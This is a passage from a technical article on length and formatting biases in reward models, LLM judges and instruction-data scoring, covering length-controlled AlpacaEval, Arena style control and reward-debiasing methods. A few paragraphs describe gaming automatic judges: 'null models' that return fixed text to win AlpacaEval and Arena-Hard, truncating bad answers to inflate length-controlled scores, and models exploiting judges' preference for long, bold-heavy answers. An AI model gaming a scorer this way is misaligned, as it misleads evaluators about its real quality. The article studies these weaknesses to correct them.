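| RLHFlow, iterative DPO | 41.5 | 48.7 | 31.3 | 82.1 | 64.0 |
| OpenRLHF, PPO | 7.9 | 57.4 | 33.4 | 74.1 | 67.7 |

All three methods made bold text and lists more common in answers. Iterative DPO had the largest effect, raising the share of answers with bold text from 0.37% to 26.9% and the share with lists from 27% to 55.6%.

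The model from RLHFlow, one of the other two projects, used bold text in 41.5% of its answers, more than any model trained with the contaminated reward model. Ordinary preference data can therefore produce the same frequent use of bold without deliberate contamination, so the table cannot show how much of the increase in the other models came from the added pairs.

Iterative training had a larger effect than offline DPO because the model's own answers supplied the data. Only 0.37% of the SFT model's answers contained bold text, so with five answers per prompt, the reward model could have selected a bold answer for at most about 2% of prompts. Zhang and colleagues report that one round of iterative DPO produced a model about as biased as offline DPO did. If 4.2% of that model's answers contained bold text, up to 21% of prompts in the next round could have had a bold answer. The reward model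 therefore has more opportunities to favour bold text with each round.

Some of the added formatting may have made the answers better. The win rate of the model trained with iterative DPO more than tripled, but its GSM8K score rose by less than four points and its HumanEval score fell slightly. These tests do not rule out a real improvement, because a preference-trained model can become more helpful without getting better at maths or programming. But the length-controlled win rate corrects only for length, and GPT-4 judges tend to give higher ratings to answers with bold text and lists, so some of the increase probably came from layout.

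### When the selected answers become training data

Best-of-$n$ sampling gave a smaller increase. Zhang and colleagues generated candidate answers with Llama 3 8B Instruct and used the reward model contaminated with both patterns to choose among them. As the number of candidates grew, the share of selected answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. Selection by the other reward models, including the uncontaminated one, also increased both patterns.

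A reward model that always chose an answer with bold text when one was available would have had a larger effect. If each answer had an independent 42.8% chance of containing bold text, at least one of five candidates would contain it 94% of the time. So either the reward model was responding mostly to other things, or all the answers to a prompt often had the same layout.

The result is relevant to instruction data because some developers fine-tune a model on its own best-scored answers. Zhang and colleagues name several such methods, including RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), and note that the approach is common for reasoning tasks. In a dataset built this way, about 52% of the responses would contain bold text instead of 43%. A model that reproduced this share would use bold text more often, and the share could rise again if that model were used to write the next dataset.

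DPO also made bold text and lists more common when Zhang and colleagues started from Llama 3 8B Instruct. They built 59,000 pairs from the model's own answers and repeated the training with four reward models. Both patterns increased every time, even with the reward model whose preference data contained no formatted responses.

### What a developer may want an assistant to write

Llama 3 8B Instruct, a released assistant, used bold text in about 43% of its answers and lists in about 57%. Whether that is too much depends partly on what its developer wants. A scorer that favours Markdown may be following instructions, so the developer's written guidelines are relevant to what counts as a bias.

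OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, makes Markdown the default format for text answers. This gives OpenAI a reason to prefer Markdown over other notations. The guideline permits headings and bullet points but does not require them or specify how many an answer should have.

OpenAI gives reasons for both longer and shorter responses. It says assistants should be thorough, do laborious tasks without complaint, and produce work the user can use immediately, such as a complete email or working code. It also says they should avoid redundant text, which wastes users' time and the money of developers who pay by the token.

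The examples show why a fixed bonus or penalty for length would not fit these guidelines. When a user asks for every week between two dates several months apart, the assistant should write out the whole list. When a user who has already received installation instructions asks for a code example, the assistant should give the code without repeating the instructions. A scorer would need to see the earlier conversation to judge the second answer correctly, because the instructions might be useful to a user who had not already received them.

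The right length also depends on whether the user reads or hears the answer. For voice conversations, OpenAI asks for concise, conversational replies. In one example, a user casually asks whether an arcade game was much the same as its predecessor, and an encyclopaedic reply of several paragraphs counts as too verbose, even though its extra facts are relevant to the game. A developer who uses the same quality scores for voice and text data could therefore select the wrong responses for one of them.

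In its guidelines, OpenAI also discourages excessive hedging, disclaimers and repeated apologies, but it wants assistants to be open about uncertainty. A scorer that only penalised words such as "may" and "perhaps" would help reduce hedging but wouldn't help assistants be open about uncertainty.

These passages come from the October 2025 version of the document, which OpenAI updated in August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention changes on teenagers, false premises and models' capabilities, along with smaller edits. They do not mention any change to length or formatting, but the smaller edits could have included one.

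Guidelines also describe an aim, which a model's actual writing may not meet. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call the Model Spec a "north star" and present tests of how well models follow it. An assistant that writes too much could have learned to do so despite its guidelines.

### Tracing a habit to data scoring

Bold text probably comes from post-training. The SFT-only version of Llama 3 8B used it in 0.37% of answers, while Meta's Instruct version of the same model used it in about 43%. The two figures may come from different prompts, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Meta's version went through both SFT and preference training, so the comparison does not show which stage was responsible.

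SFT alone can make a model write long answers. After SFT on Alpaca's 1,000 longest responses, Llama-2-7B wrote longer answers (1,810 characters, partly because of runaway answers) than Llama-2-Chat-7B (1,479), which Meta had trained on about three million preference pairs. A developer therefore cannot tell from length alone whether SFT or preference training caused an assistant's long answers.

Preference training of one model can also affect the SFT of another, because many of the language models that write instruction data have already had preference training. If an assistant learned from human votes to use lists, the SFT data it wrote would contain lists too. A model trained on that data could then write lists before any preference training of its own, even if nobody had scored the data. This may be why the SFT-only version of Llama 3 8B already used lists in 27% of its answers.

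Human taste is another explanation, and it can act at every stage. A scorer that accurately predicted people's votes in LMSYS-Arena would select for length, bold text and lists, and preference training on those votes would favour the same features. The resulting habit might reflect what people want or a human bias that the scorer had learned.

The experiments support a causal role for both data selection and preference training, but they examine the two stages separately. Zhao and colleagues compared ways of selecting SFT data without adding preference training, while Zhang and colleagues started with finished SFT models and did not vary how the SFT data had been selected. To measure the contribution of data scoring, researchers would need to fine-tune one base model on the highest-scoring examples and on an equally large random sample, then give both versions the same preference training.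 Measuring length and layout after each stage would show whether preference training preserves, increases or removes a bias from the SFT data.

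## Length and style control in model evaluation

Researchers usually compare data selection methods by the win rates of the models trained on each selection. If the judge and the quality scores both favour long answers, the evaluation hides the length bias in the scores. Several groups have tried to correct win rates for length, and later for layout and tone.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

For each AlpacaEval instruction, a GPT-4 Turbo judge gives a probability that the model's answer is better than a baseline answer, also written by GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) ask what the win rate would be if the two answers always had the same length. They estimate this without editing any answers, by fitting a logistic regression to the judge's preferences and using it to predict those preferences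 with the length difference set to zero.

For a model $m$, a baseline $b$ and an instruction $x$, the regression is

$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\Big(\frac{d}{s_d}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

The model term is the judge's general preference for one model over the other. In the length term, $d$ is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, $s_d$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $\phi_{m,b}$ is the strength of the length effect. The $\tanh$ limits the scaled difference to between −1 and 1, so extra length has less effect as the difference grows. In the instruction term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and $\psi_m - \psi_b$ is the effect of that difficulty on the comparison.

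Suppose the model term is 0.2, the length coefficient is 0.8 and the instruction term is zero. If the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is $0.8 \times \tanh(1) = 0.61$. The sum is 0.81, which gives a win rate of about 69%. Without the length term, the sum is 0.2 and the win rate is about 55%. The table shows the same model at other length differences.

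| Length difference (standard deviations) | Length term | Sum | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.61 | −0.41 | 40% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 55% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 69% |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 73% |

The length-controlled win rate is the average of these zero-difference predictions over all the instructions:

$$\text{LC win rate} = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

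Dubois and colleagues first estimate the instruction difficulties from all the models on the leaderboard. They then hold the difficulties fixed and fit the other coefficients for each model separately, so adding a new model does not change the other models' scores. The adjusted score still behaves like a win rate, in that a model scores 50% against itself and swapping the model and the baseline changes a score of 30% to 70%.

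$\phi_{m,b}$ comes from one model's comparisons, so it depends on whether that model wins more often when its answers are relatively long. A model that writes more about subjects it knows well will show this pattern even if the judge ignores length. The instruction term removes only part of the problem because it describes what is hard for the baseline.

The prediction is also less certain for a model whose answers are nearly always shorter than the baseline's, because the regression has few comparisons where the two answers are close in length. Such models are common in research on data selection. For example, Zhao and colleagues' Llama-2-7B model trained on all of Alpaca averaged 586 characters per answer, while GPT-4 Turbo averages 2,049.

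### Concise and verbose prompts

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking models either to be as concise as possible while including the necessary information, or to give as much detail as possible. If a metric depends mainly on content, its scores should change little between the two. The table gives the percentage win rates for four of the six models.

| Model | Raw: concise | Raw: ordinary | Raw: detailed | Controlled: concise | Controlled: ordinary | Controlled: detailed |
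|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 15.8 | 23.2 | 21.6 | 30.2 | 33.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |

Asking for detail raised GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate by 14.3 points but its length-controlled win rate by only 1.6. Across the models, length control reduced the standard deviation of the three win rates, relative to their mean, from about 25% to 10%.

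Claude 2.1 still gained 12 points when prompted for detailed rather than concise answers. This sensitivity may not be a fault in the metric, because an answer written to be as short as possible could leave out something the user needs.

The control also changed the leaderboard. GPT-4 from June 2023, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and moved up 20 places. An open Mistral model from Snorkel, trained with DPO and set to choose the best of 16 answers, averaged 2,616 characters. It fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and moved down eight places. Dubois and colleagues say such changes are consistent with open models having exploited the benchmark's length bias.

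The standard for a good ranking was Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on answers from two anonymous models. Length control raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with the Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The evidence for this improvement is not conclusive, since a bootstrap test gave a p-value of 0.07.

The Arena is also an awkward standard for testing whether a metric is free of length bias, because its voters favour longer answers too. If the improvement is real, GPT-4 Turbo's raw verdicts probably favoured longer answers more strongly than the voters did, or in different cases.

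### Style control for human votes

Chatbot Arena ranks models with a Bradley-Terry regression on the votes, in which each model has a strength $\beta$. In August 2024, LMSYS, the group that ran the site, introduced a version that also accounts for length and Markdown. As LMSYS's *Does style matter?* explains, the regression becomes

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \lambda_k z_k\Big), \qquad z_k = \text{normalise}\!\left(\frac{f_{k,A} - f_{k,B}}{f_{k,A} + f_{k,B}}\right)$$

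Here $f_{k,A}$ is the amount of style feature $k$ in answer A, and $\lambda_k$ is that feature's effect on the vote. The features are the numbers of tokens, headers, bold elements and lists. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative, so a 20-token gap counts for much more between answers of 40 and 20 tokens ($20/60 = 0.33$) than between answers of 520 and 500 tokens ($20/1020 = 0.02$).

LMSYS fitted the regression with different sets of features:

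| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and Markdown | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length has by far the largest effect. Assuming normalisation gives each feature a standard deviation of one, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally strong model's answer would win about 56% of votes. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text would win only 50.5%. The Markdown coefficients are two to four times as large when length is left out, probably because formatted answers tend to be longer.

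Arena voters only weakly prefer bold text, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured an 89.5% win rate for it with GPT-4 Turbo as judge. The figures are not directly comparable, because Zhang and colleagues compared the same answer with and without bold, while the Arena regression compares different answers. They still suggest that an LLM judge can reward layout far more than voters do.

The rankings changed most for small models that write long, heavily formatted answers. The table shows some of the overall ranks.

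| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

LMSYS also names Llama 3.1 405B among the models that rise substantially, but its tables show no change overall and a rise of one place on hard prompts.

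Style control began as an alternative view of the leaderboard and later became the default. According to the site's *Leaderboard Changelog*, LMArena (now Arena) set its search leaderboard to ordinary Bradley-Terry scores in August 2025 because style had different effects in search. This implies that style control was already the default for ordinary chat. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a third-party tracker, still lists style control as the default view of the text ranking in data from October 2026.

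Arena has since used the same method to control for other biases. In May 2026, it began counting votes from ordinary chats that the site had turned into comparisons. Those votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies, so Arena added a term for each bias.

### Tone and emojis

LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025) extended style control to emojis and tone. It used Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort each model's replies into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive replies beat neutral ones in 64% of comparisons and negative ones in 78%. Very negative replies beat negative ones in 65%, which LMArena attributes to users who ask a chatbot to insult them as a joke.

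These win rates do not account for which models used each tone, but the regression does. Its coefficients were 0.0285 for a very positive tone, −0.0258 for a neutral one and −0.0039 for emojis, compared with 0.2381 for length. A very positive tone therefore seems to help a little, and emojis hardly matter once the regression accounts for tone.

Adding these controls lowered the rank of an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Arena said that Meta should have made clear that this version was customised "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The drop suggests that some of the model's advantage came from style, although the regression cannot show whether Meta intended that.

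### SEAL Showdown

The data company Scale AI applied similar controls to a different group of voters in *SEAL Showdown* (2025). Registered users chat with a model of their choice, and the application sometimes shows them an anonymous second answer to compare. An answer won 67% of comparisons when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other and 20% when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. The figures do not add up to 100% because users could also call both answers good or both bad.

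Scale AI's regression controls for differences in token count, Markdown elements and loading time. The table shows how each control changed the ranks of six models.

| Model | No control | Length | Markdown | Loading time | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, extended thinking | 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
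| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 10 | 5 | 11 | 9 |

The Gemini models wrote the longest answers and lost the most from length control. OpenAI's o3 often returned plain text, and controlling for Markdown moved it from ninth to fifth. The same problem can affect any comparison of fine-tuned models, because a model can lose votes for not using a notation that the interface happens to display well.

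Controlling for loading time could sometimes penalize better answers as well as remove bias. Users preferred slower answers, and Scale AI suggests that they may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought. But a model that uses the extra time to reason may also give a better answer. Claude models with extended thinking beat their faster versions on difficult prompts, though not on easier ones.

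### Matching lengths

Another approach is to compare answers of similar length. Hu and colleagues built AdapAlpaca to do this, after proposing that length affects win rates mainly because longer answers contain more information. GPT-4 wrote five reference answers to each AlpacaEval instruction, one in each 200-word range from 0 to 1,000 words. The benchmark compares a model's answer with the reference in the same range, so a 650-word answer is compared with a reference of 600 to 800 words.

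Hu and colleagues tested the benchmark on GPT-4's concise and detailed answers from their earlier experiment, and on "enhanced" answers from a prompt that asked for relevant and logical detail. All figures are win rates in per cent.

| Answer style | People, ordinary reference | GPT-4, ordinary reference | Length-controlled win rate | People, matched reference | GPT-4, matched reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
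| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Enhanced | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

The length-controlled win rates differ from people's verdicts on the ordinary references by 7 to 24 points, and Hu and colleagues take this as a sign of inherent problems with the metric. That comparison is unfair because the people judged answers of different lengths, while the metric estimates the win rate if the lengths were equal.

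Human judgments of the matched references are a better test. Compared with those judgments, the length-controlled win rate is off by 5.6 points for concise answers, 1.9 for detailed ones and 9.5 for enhanced ones. GPT-4's raw win rate is off by 13.6, 9.8 and 11.3 points, so length control reduces the error in all three cases. It also overcorrects in all three, scoring concise answers too high and longer answers too low.

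Even at similar lengths, people preferred the enhanced answers to GPT-4's references 58.9% of the time, so the prompt seems to have improved more than length. A researcher who relied only on the length-controlled win rate of 49.4% would miss this improvement and could reject a data selection method that made answers both longer and better.

AdapAlpaca's results matched human judgments to within about one point, but two answers in the same length range can still differ by almost 200 words. Even an instruction that needs only a 50-word answer has a reference of 800 to 1,000 words, which GPT-4 may have had to pad. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that fitting an answer to a set length could change its quality. If the reference is padded, a model that rambles would look better than it should. GPT-4 also wrote all the answers used in the comparison with human judgments, so the close match may not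 hold for other models.

Hu and colleagues also used AdapAlpaca to check how much of preference training's benefit comes from length. They compared the TÜLU 2 models before and after DPO, which made answers about 40% longer.

| Model size | AlpacaEval, before and after DPO | Gain | AdapAlpaca, before and after DPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 3.6 → 8.3 | 4.7 | 5.8 → 9.0 | 3.2 |
| 13B | 4.4 → 10.8 | 6.5 | 8.1 → 13.2 | 5.1 |
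| 70B | 7.3 → 15.7 | 8.3 | 10.9 → 17.9 | 7.0 |

Most of the gain in percentage points remained when the lengths matched, so DPO seems to have improved the answers as well as lengthening them. The relative gain shrank more. The 7B model's win rate rose 2.3-fold on AlpacaEval but only 1.5-fold on AdapAlpaca, where it started higher because the references were shorter.

### When length carries quality

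All these regressions use observational data, so they cannot separate a preference for length from a preference for a quality that makes answers longer. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where a step-by-step explanation makes an answer both longer and better. The regression may attribute the improvement to length and remove it from the score. LMSYS proposed randomised trials, in which researchers would vary length or Markdown themselves.

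A controlled win rate is still useful because it measures something narrower than the raw win rate. If a fine-tuned model wins on both, longer answers are unlikely to be the main reason. If it wins only on the raw measure, the extra text may be valuable or it may be padding, and finding out which requires human judgment or tests with correct answers.

Neither regression nor length matching measures whether a model chooses a suitable length. A user who wanted one sentence and received a page is worse off, but a length-controlled win rate estimates the result as if both answers had been equally long. Researchers can report average answer length beside the win rate, as AlpacaEval's leaderboard does, though a model can have a reasonable average even if its answers are too long for some requests and too short for others.

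### Formatting and manipulation

Formatting can also still influence the judge after length is controlled, so length control cannot show how much of the gain from Zhang and colleagues' iterative DPO came from layout. Dubois and colleagues point out that the regression can include other features, as the Arena's does. But the effects of correlated features are hard to separate, as the Arena's Markdown coefficients show, and researchers can only control for features they have thought to measure.

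A developer could also exploit the correction. If someone cuts a model's bad answers to a few characters and leaves its best ones intact, a simple regression will attribute the losses to shortness and predict many wins at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to answers from GPT-4, the raw win rate was 3.7% and the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%. They therefore added a penalty on large length coefficients, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the model first. This reduced the length-controlled win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

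They also tested two simpler corrections. The length-balanced win rate is the average of two win rates, one for comparisons where the model's answer is longer than the baseline's and one for those where it is shorter. The length-normalised win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average length difference.

| Metric | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Variation between prompts | Gain from truncating bad answers (points) |
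|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

The balanced version is easy to manipulate because a few good long answers can make up one of its two groups. The normalised version resists truncation best among the corrections, but its result is no longer clearly interpretable as a win rate.

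Even a model that ignores the question can score well. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested "null models", which return the same text to every instruction. One reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval, against 57.5% for the best verified model at the time. Its raw win rate was 76.9%, so length control raised a score that was already undeserved. Zheng and colleagues attribute the increase to the fixed text being short.

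The main weakness here was in the judge, since the null model did equally well on two benchmarks that do not use AlpacaEval's length control, scoring 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. Its text was a deliberate attack, and ordinary self-praise had win rates below 1%. A model fine-tuned on selected data is unlikely to produce such an attack by accident, and anyone who read a few of its answers would notice. But a statistical correction for length does not prevent such attacks on public leaderboards, where developers have a reason to cheat.

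### Rescoring the longest-response baseline

In Yang and colleagues' comparison of data selection methods, the longest-response baseline had a higher win rate than Repr Filter before length control but a lower one after it. Length control raised both win rates, which would be expected if both models wrote shorter answers than GPT-4 Turbo. Repr Filter's win rate nearly doubled, while the baseline's rose by a fifth.

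Length control could also reverse some of Zhao and colleagues' results. Llama-2-7B had a raw win rate of 3.16% when fine-tuned on Alpaca's longest responses and 2.74% when fine-tuned on the full dataset. These rates differ by only about 0.15 in log-odds, the scale on which the regression adds its terms. With the length coefficient of 0.8 from the worked example, a gap of 0.18 between the two models' squashed length differences would cancel that advantage. Their answers averaged 1,810 and 586 characters, respectively, so the gap could easily be that large.

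The actual effect depends on each model's length coefficient, which is hard to estimate when a model loses about 97% of its comparisons. A reversal on AlpacaEval would not affect Zhao and colleagues' other evidence, including the human preferences and the comparisons between answers of similar length.

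## Correcting the scores of training examples

Length control corrects the win rate of a finished model. A developer can apply the same idea earlier, to the scores used to select training examples. The simplest method is to fit a straight line to score against length across the pool, then subtract the part of each score that length predicts.

The table applies this to an invented pool of six responses.

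| Length (tokens) | Score | Score predicted from length | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.0 | 6.29 | −0.29 |
| 200 | 7.5 | 6.67 | +0.83 |
| 300 | 6.5 | 7.06 | −0.56 |
| 400 | 7.0 | 7.44 | −0.44 |
| 500 | 8.5 | 7.83 | +0.67 |
| 600 | 8.0 | 8.21 | −0.21 |

The fitted line rises by about 0.39 points per 100 tokens. A developer who keeps the two responses with the highest raw scores gets the 500- and 600-token ones. Ranking by the last column instead selects the 200- and 500-token responses, which lowers the average length of the selection from 550 tokens to 350, the pool's average.

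### When longer answers really are better

Like the regressions for win rates, this one cannot separate a bias from a real advantage. In the earlier model of a score, $s = q + c\,\ell + \varepsilon$, the slope of the fitted line is

$$b = c + \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(q,\ell)}{\operatorname{Var}(\ell)}$$

Here $c$ is the length bias, and the second term is the real relationship between quality and length in the pool. Subtracting $b\,\ell$ removes both.

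If the scores in the table measured quality perfectly, $c$ would be zero, and the correction would lower the average quality of the selection from 8.25 to 8.0 by replacing an answer with a quality of 8.0 with one of 7.5. Conversely, if the long answers in a pool ramble, the second term is negative and can cancel $c$, in which case the correction leaves a biased scorer's scores unchanged.

A developer can avoid both mistakes by estimating $c$ separately, from pairs of responses that differ only in padding. In the invented pool, the 600-token answer scores 0.5 points more than the 200-token one and is 400 tokens longer, so it still scores higher after any correction smaller than 0.125 points per 100 tokens. If 100 tokens of padding raised scores by 0.10 points, the right correction would not change the original selection.

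### Post-hoc reward calibration

The relationship between reward and length is often curved. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, therefore replace the straight line with a flexible curve. They assume that a reward model's score for a response $x$ is the sum of a calibrated reward and a bias that depends only on length:

$$r(x) = r^*(x) + g(|x|)$$

Their first method estimates $g$ with a local average, the mean reward of responses of about the same length. If responses of around 800 characters averaged 2.1 and those of around 1,600 averaged 2.9, a 1,600-character response would lose 0.8 points relative to an 800-character one. The result depends on the range of lengths counted as "about the same". A wide range mixes responses with different biases, while a narrow one may contain too few responses for a reliable average.

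The second method, locally weighted regression, fits a separate line around each response. It uses a fixed share of the pool, the responses closest in length, and gives each the weight

$$w = \left(1 - \left(\frac{d}{D}\right)^3\right)^3$$

where $d$ is the difference in length and $D$ is the largest difference in that neighbourhood. A response halfway to the edge has a weight of 0.67, and one nine tenths of the way has a weight of 0.02. The method then repeats the fit with less weight on outliers and subtracts the fitted value from the reward. Correcting 300,000 scores takes about 30 seconds on one CPU and needs no retraining.

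Huang and colleagues tested the corrections on 33 reward models with RewardBench. They also tested a common fixed penalty of 0.001 points per character. The last column gives the average absolute rank correlation between reward and length.

| Correction | Average gain on RewardBench (points) | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.293 |
| Fixed penalty | 2.18 | 0.209 |
| Local average | 2.29 | 0.039 |
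| Locally weighted regression | 2.93 | 0.023 |
| Fixed penalty, then regression | 3.11 | 0.023 |

The paper's headline gain of 3.11 points comes from the combination in the last row. The regression alone achieves most of that gain, and it lowers the scores of only five models, by about one point at most.

A fixed penalty works poorly because reward models use different scales. Eurus-RM-7B gives rewards in the hundreds, so the penalty left their correlation with length at 0.31. For OffsetBias, the correlation was almost zero before the penalty (−0.04) and −0.30 after it. Regression brought the correlation close to zero for Eurus-RM-7B and left it at −0.04 for OffsetBias.

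The gains on RewardBench are partly due to the benchmark, where always choosing the shorter answer gets 60% of pairs right, and 90% in the hardest chat category. Moving any scorer towards shorter answers therefore tends to raise its accuracy. Huang and colleagues multiplied the correction by a constant $\gamma$, where 1 is the normal strength. The best average gain, 3.14 points, came at $\gamma = 1.4$, which makes the reward models favour short answers. A developer who tuned the correction on RewardBench would therefore choose one that is too strong for data where length and quality are unrelated.

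The method also assumes that answers of different lengths are equally good on average. That may be reasonable for several answers to the same prompt, but it is doubtful for instruction data, where one response names a capital city and another explains how to build a website. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail, for example when every prompt in a set asks for a concise answer, and they suggest adjusting $\gamma$ in such cases. A developer could also fit a separate curve for each type of task.

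The same regression can correct for layout. When Huang and colleagues used the number of headers, lists and bold strings in place of length, the average gain was 1.86 points. Correcting for both gained 2.58 points, less than correcting for length alone. They suggest this is because the two features are correlated and the method gives them equal importance.

### Intervening on neurons

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) changes the reward model's internal calculations, whereas subtracting a curve adjusts only the scores it produces. The method, CIRM, targets five features: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and the share of words repeated from the prompt.

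They ran 500 examples from RewardBench through a reward model and recorded the activation of each neuron after the last token. For each feature, they selected the neurons whose activations had the strongest positive and negative rank correlations with it. When CIRM scores a new response, it replaces the activations of these neurons with their median values from the 500 examples. If $m^*$ stands for those medians, the comparison between two responses becomes

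$$r(x_1, m^*) - r(x_2, m^*)$$

The selected neurons then have the same values for both responses, so they cannot directly contribute to the difference. This removes length bias only if those neurons carry most of the information about length. It also does harm if they carry much other information, and a neuron that correlates with length may also respond to how thorough an answer is.

Shinoda and colleagues tested CIRM on GRM, a reward model with two billion parameters, and on the larger FsfairX. A search for the best settings selected 21,500 neurons in GRM (1.7%) and 1,900 in FsfairX (0.085%). The table shows percentage accuracy on the rest of RewardBench.

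| Reward model | Correction | Better answer is longer | Better answer is shorter | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | None | 89.9 | 89.3 | 89.0 |
| GRM | Regression | 90.6 | 88.4 | 88.7 |
| GRM | CIRM | 90.2 | 89.4 | 89.1 |
| FsfairX | None | 95.1 | 77.9 | 86.7 |
| FsfairX | Regression | 93.5 | 86.0 | 90.1 |
| FsfairX | CIRM | 95.3 | 78.0 | 86.8 |

For FsfairX, which had the larger length bias, regression raised accuracy by eight points on pairs where the better answer was shorter and lowered it by less than two points on the others. CIRM changed both accuracies by only about 0.1 points, although Shinoda and colleagues say that it avoids the usual trade-off, in which a correction improves one accuracy and reduces the other.

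CIRM also had little effect on how often FsfairX chose the longer response when labelling new preference pairs. The share was 63.2% without CIRM and 63.4% with it. In GRM, which had a weaker length preference to begin with, CIRM changed many more neurons, and the share fell from 54.9% to 51.7%.

### Separating quality from format during training

Developers who train their own scorer can try to prevent the bias. Zhang and colleagues gave a reward model two outputs, or heads: $r^A$ for quality and $r^D$ for a format pattern such as bold text. The sum of the two has to predict which response people preferred, so the format head can account for preferences that are due to layout. A second loss pushes the heads apart:

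$$\mathcal{L}_C = \big|\rho(r^A, n)\big| - \rho(r^D, n)$$

Here $n$ is the number of times the pattern appears in each response, and $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch. The loss is lowest when the quality head has no correlation with the pattern and the format head has a perfect one. A developer then scores responses with the quality head alone. (The paper names the format head at this point, which is probably a slip.)

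The correlation is unstable for rare patterns such as bold text, which many batches don't contain. Zhang and colleagues solved this by grouping the pairs that contain the pattern and skipping the second loss for batches without it. They compared this method with deleting every pair that contained bold text or a list. The win rates in the table measure how often the reward model preferred the version with the pattern. The other columns show accuracy on parts of RewardBench, after removing pairs that differ in these patterns.

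| Training method | Bold win rate | List win rate | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 89.0 | 92.5 | 98.3 | 71.4 | 83.1 | 85.1 |
| Two heads, with grouping | 50.5 | 53.0 | 97.2 | 72.8 | 82.9 | 89.7 |
| Delete formatted pairs | 49.0 | 52.5 | 92.2 | 64.4 | 75.5 | 81.4 |

Deleting the pairs removed the format bias just as well, but accuracy fell by about four to eight points. Zhang and colleagues attribute this drop to the loss of 57% of the pairs. The deleted pairs probably also covered tasks that call for lists, such as instructions and comparisons. Training on a random 43% of the original pairs would show how much of the drop was due to the smaller dataset alone.

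Filtering instruction data has a similar drawback. A developer who deletes every response with a list removes the format from the training set, but may also remove most of the examples in which a list is the right answer.

### Giving verbosity a negative weight

Some reward models rate several attributes of a response, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and combine the ratings in a weighted sum. Giving verbosity a negative weight acts as a length penalty. This penalty can be better targeted than one based on character count if the people who rated the training data judged verbosity relative to the request, because a long answer to a request for an essay would not count as verbose.

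A negative weight on verbosity does not guarantee that the total score is free of length bias, because the other attributes may also rise with length. If attribute $k$ has weight $w_k$ and rises by $\beta_k$ per 100 tokens, the total rises by $\sum_k w_k \beta_k$. In an invented example, 100 extra tokens raise helpfulness by 0.3, correctness by 0.1 and verbosity by 0.6. The total still rises by 0.1 with weights of 1, 1 and −0.5, but falls by 0.2 if the verbosity weight is −1.

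The weighted sum also cannot correct a bias that no attribute measures. ArmoRM, for example, still favoured bold text.

### Training on attractive wrong answers

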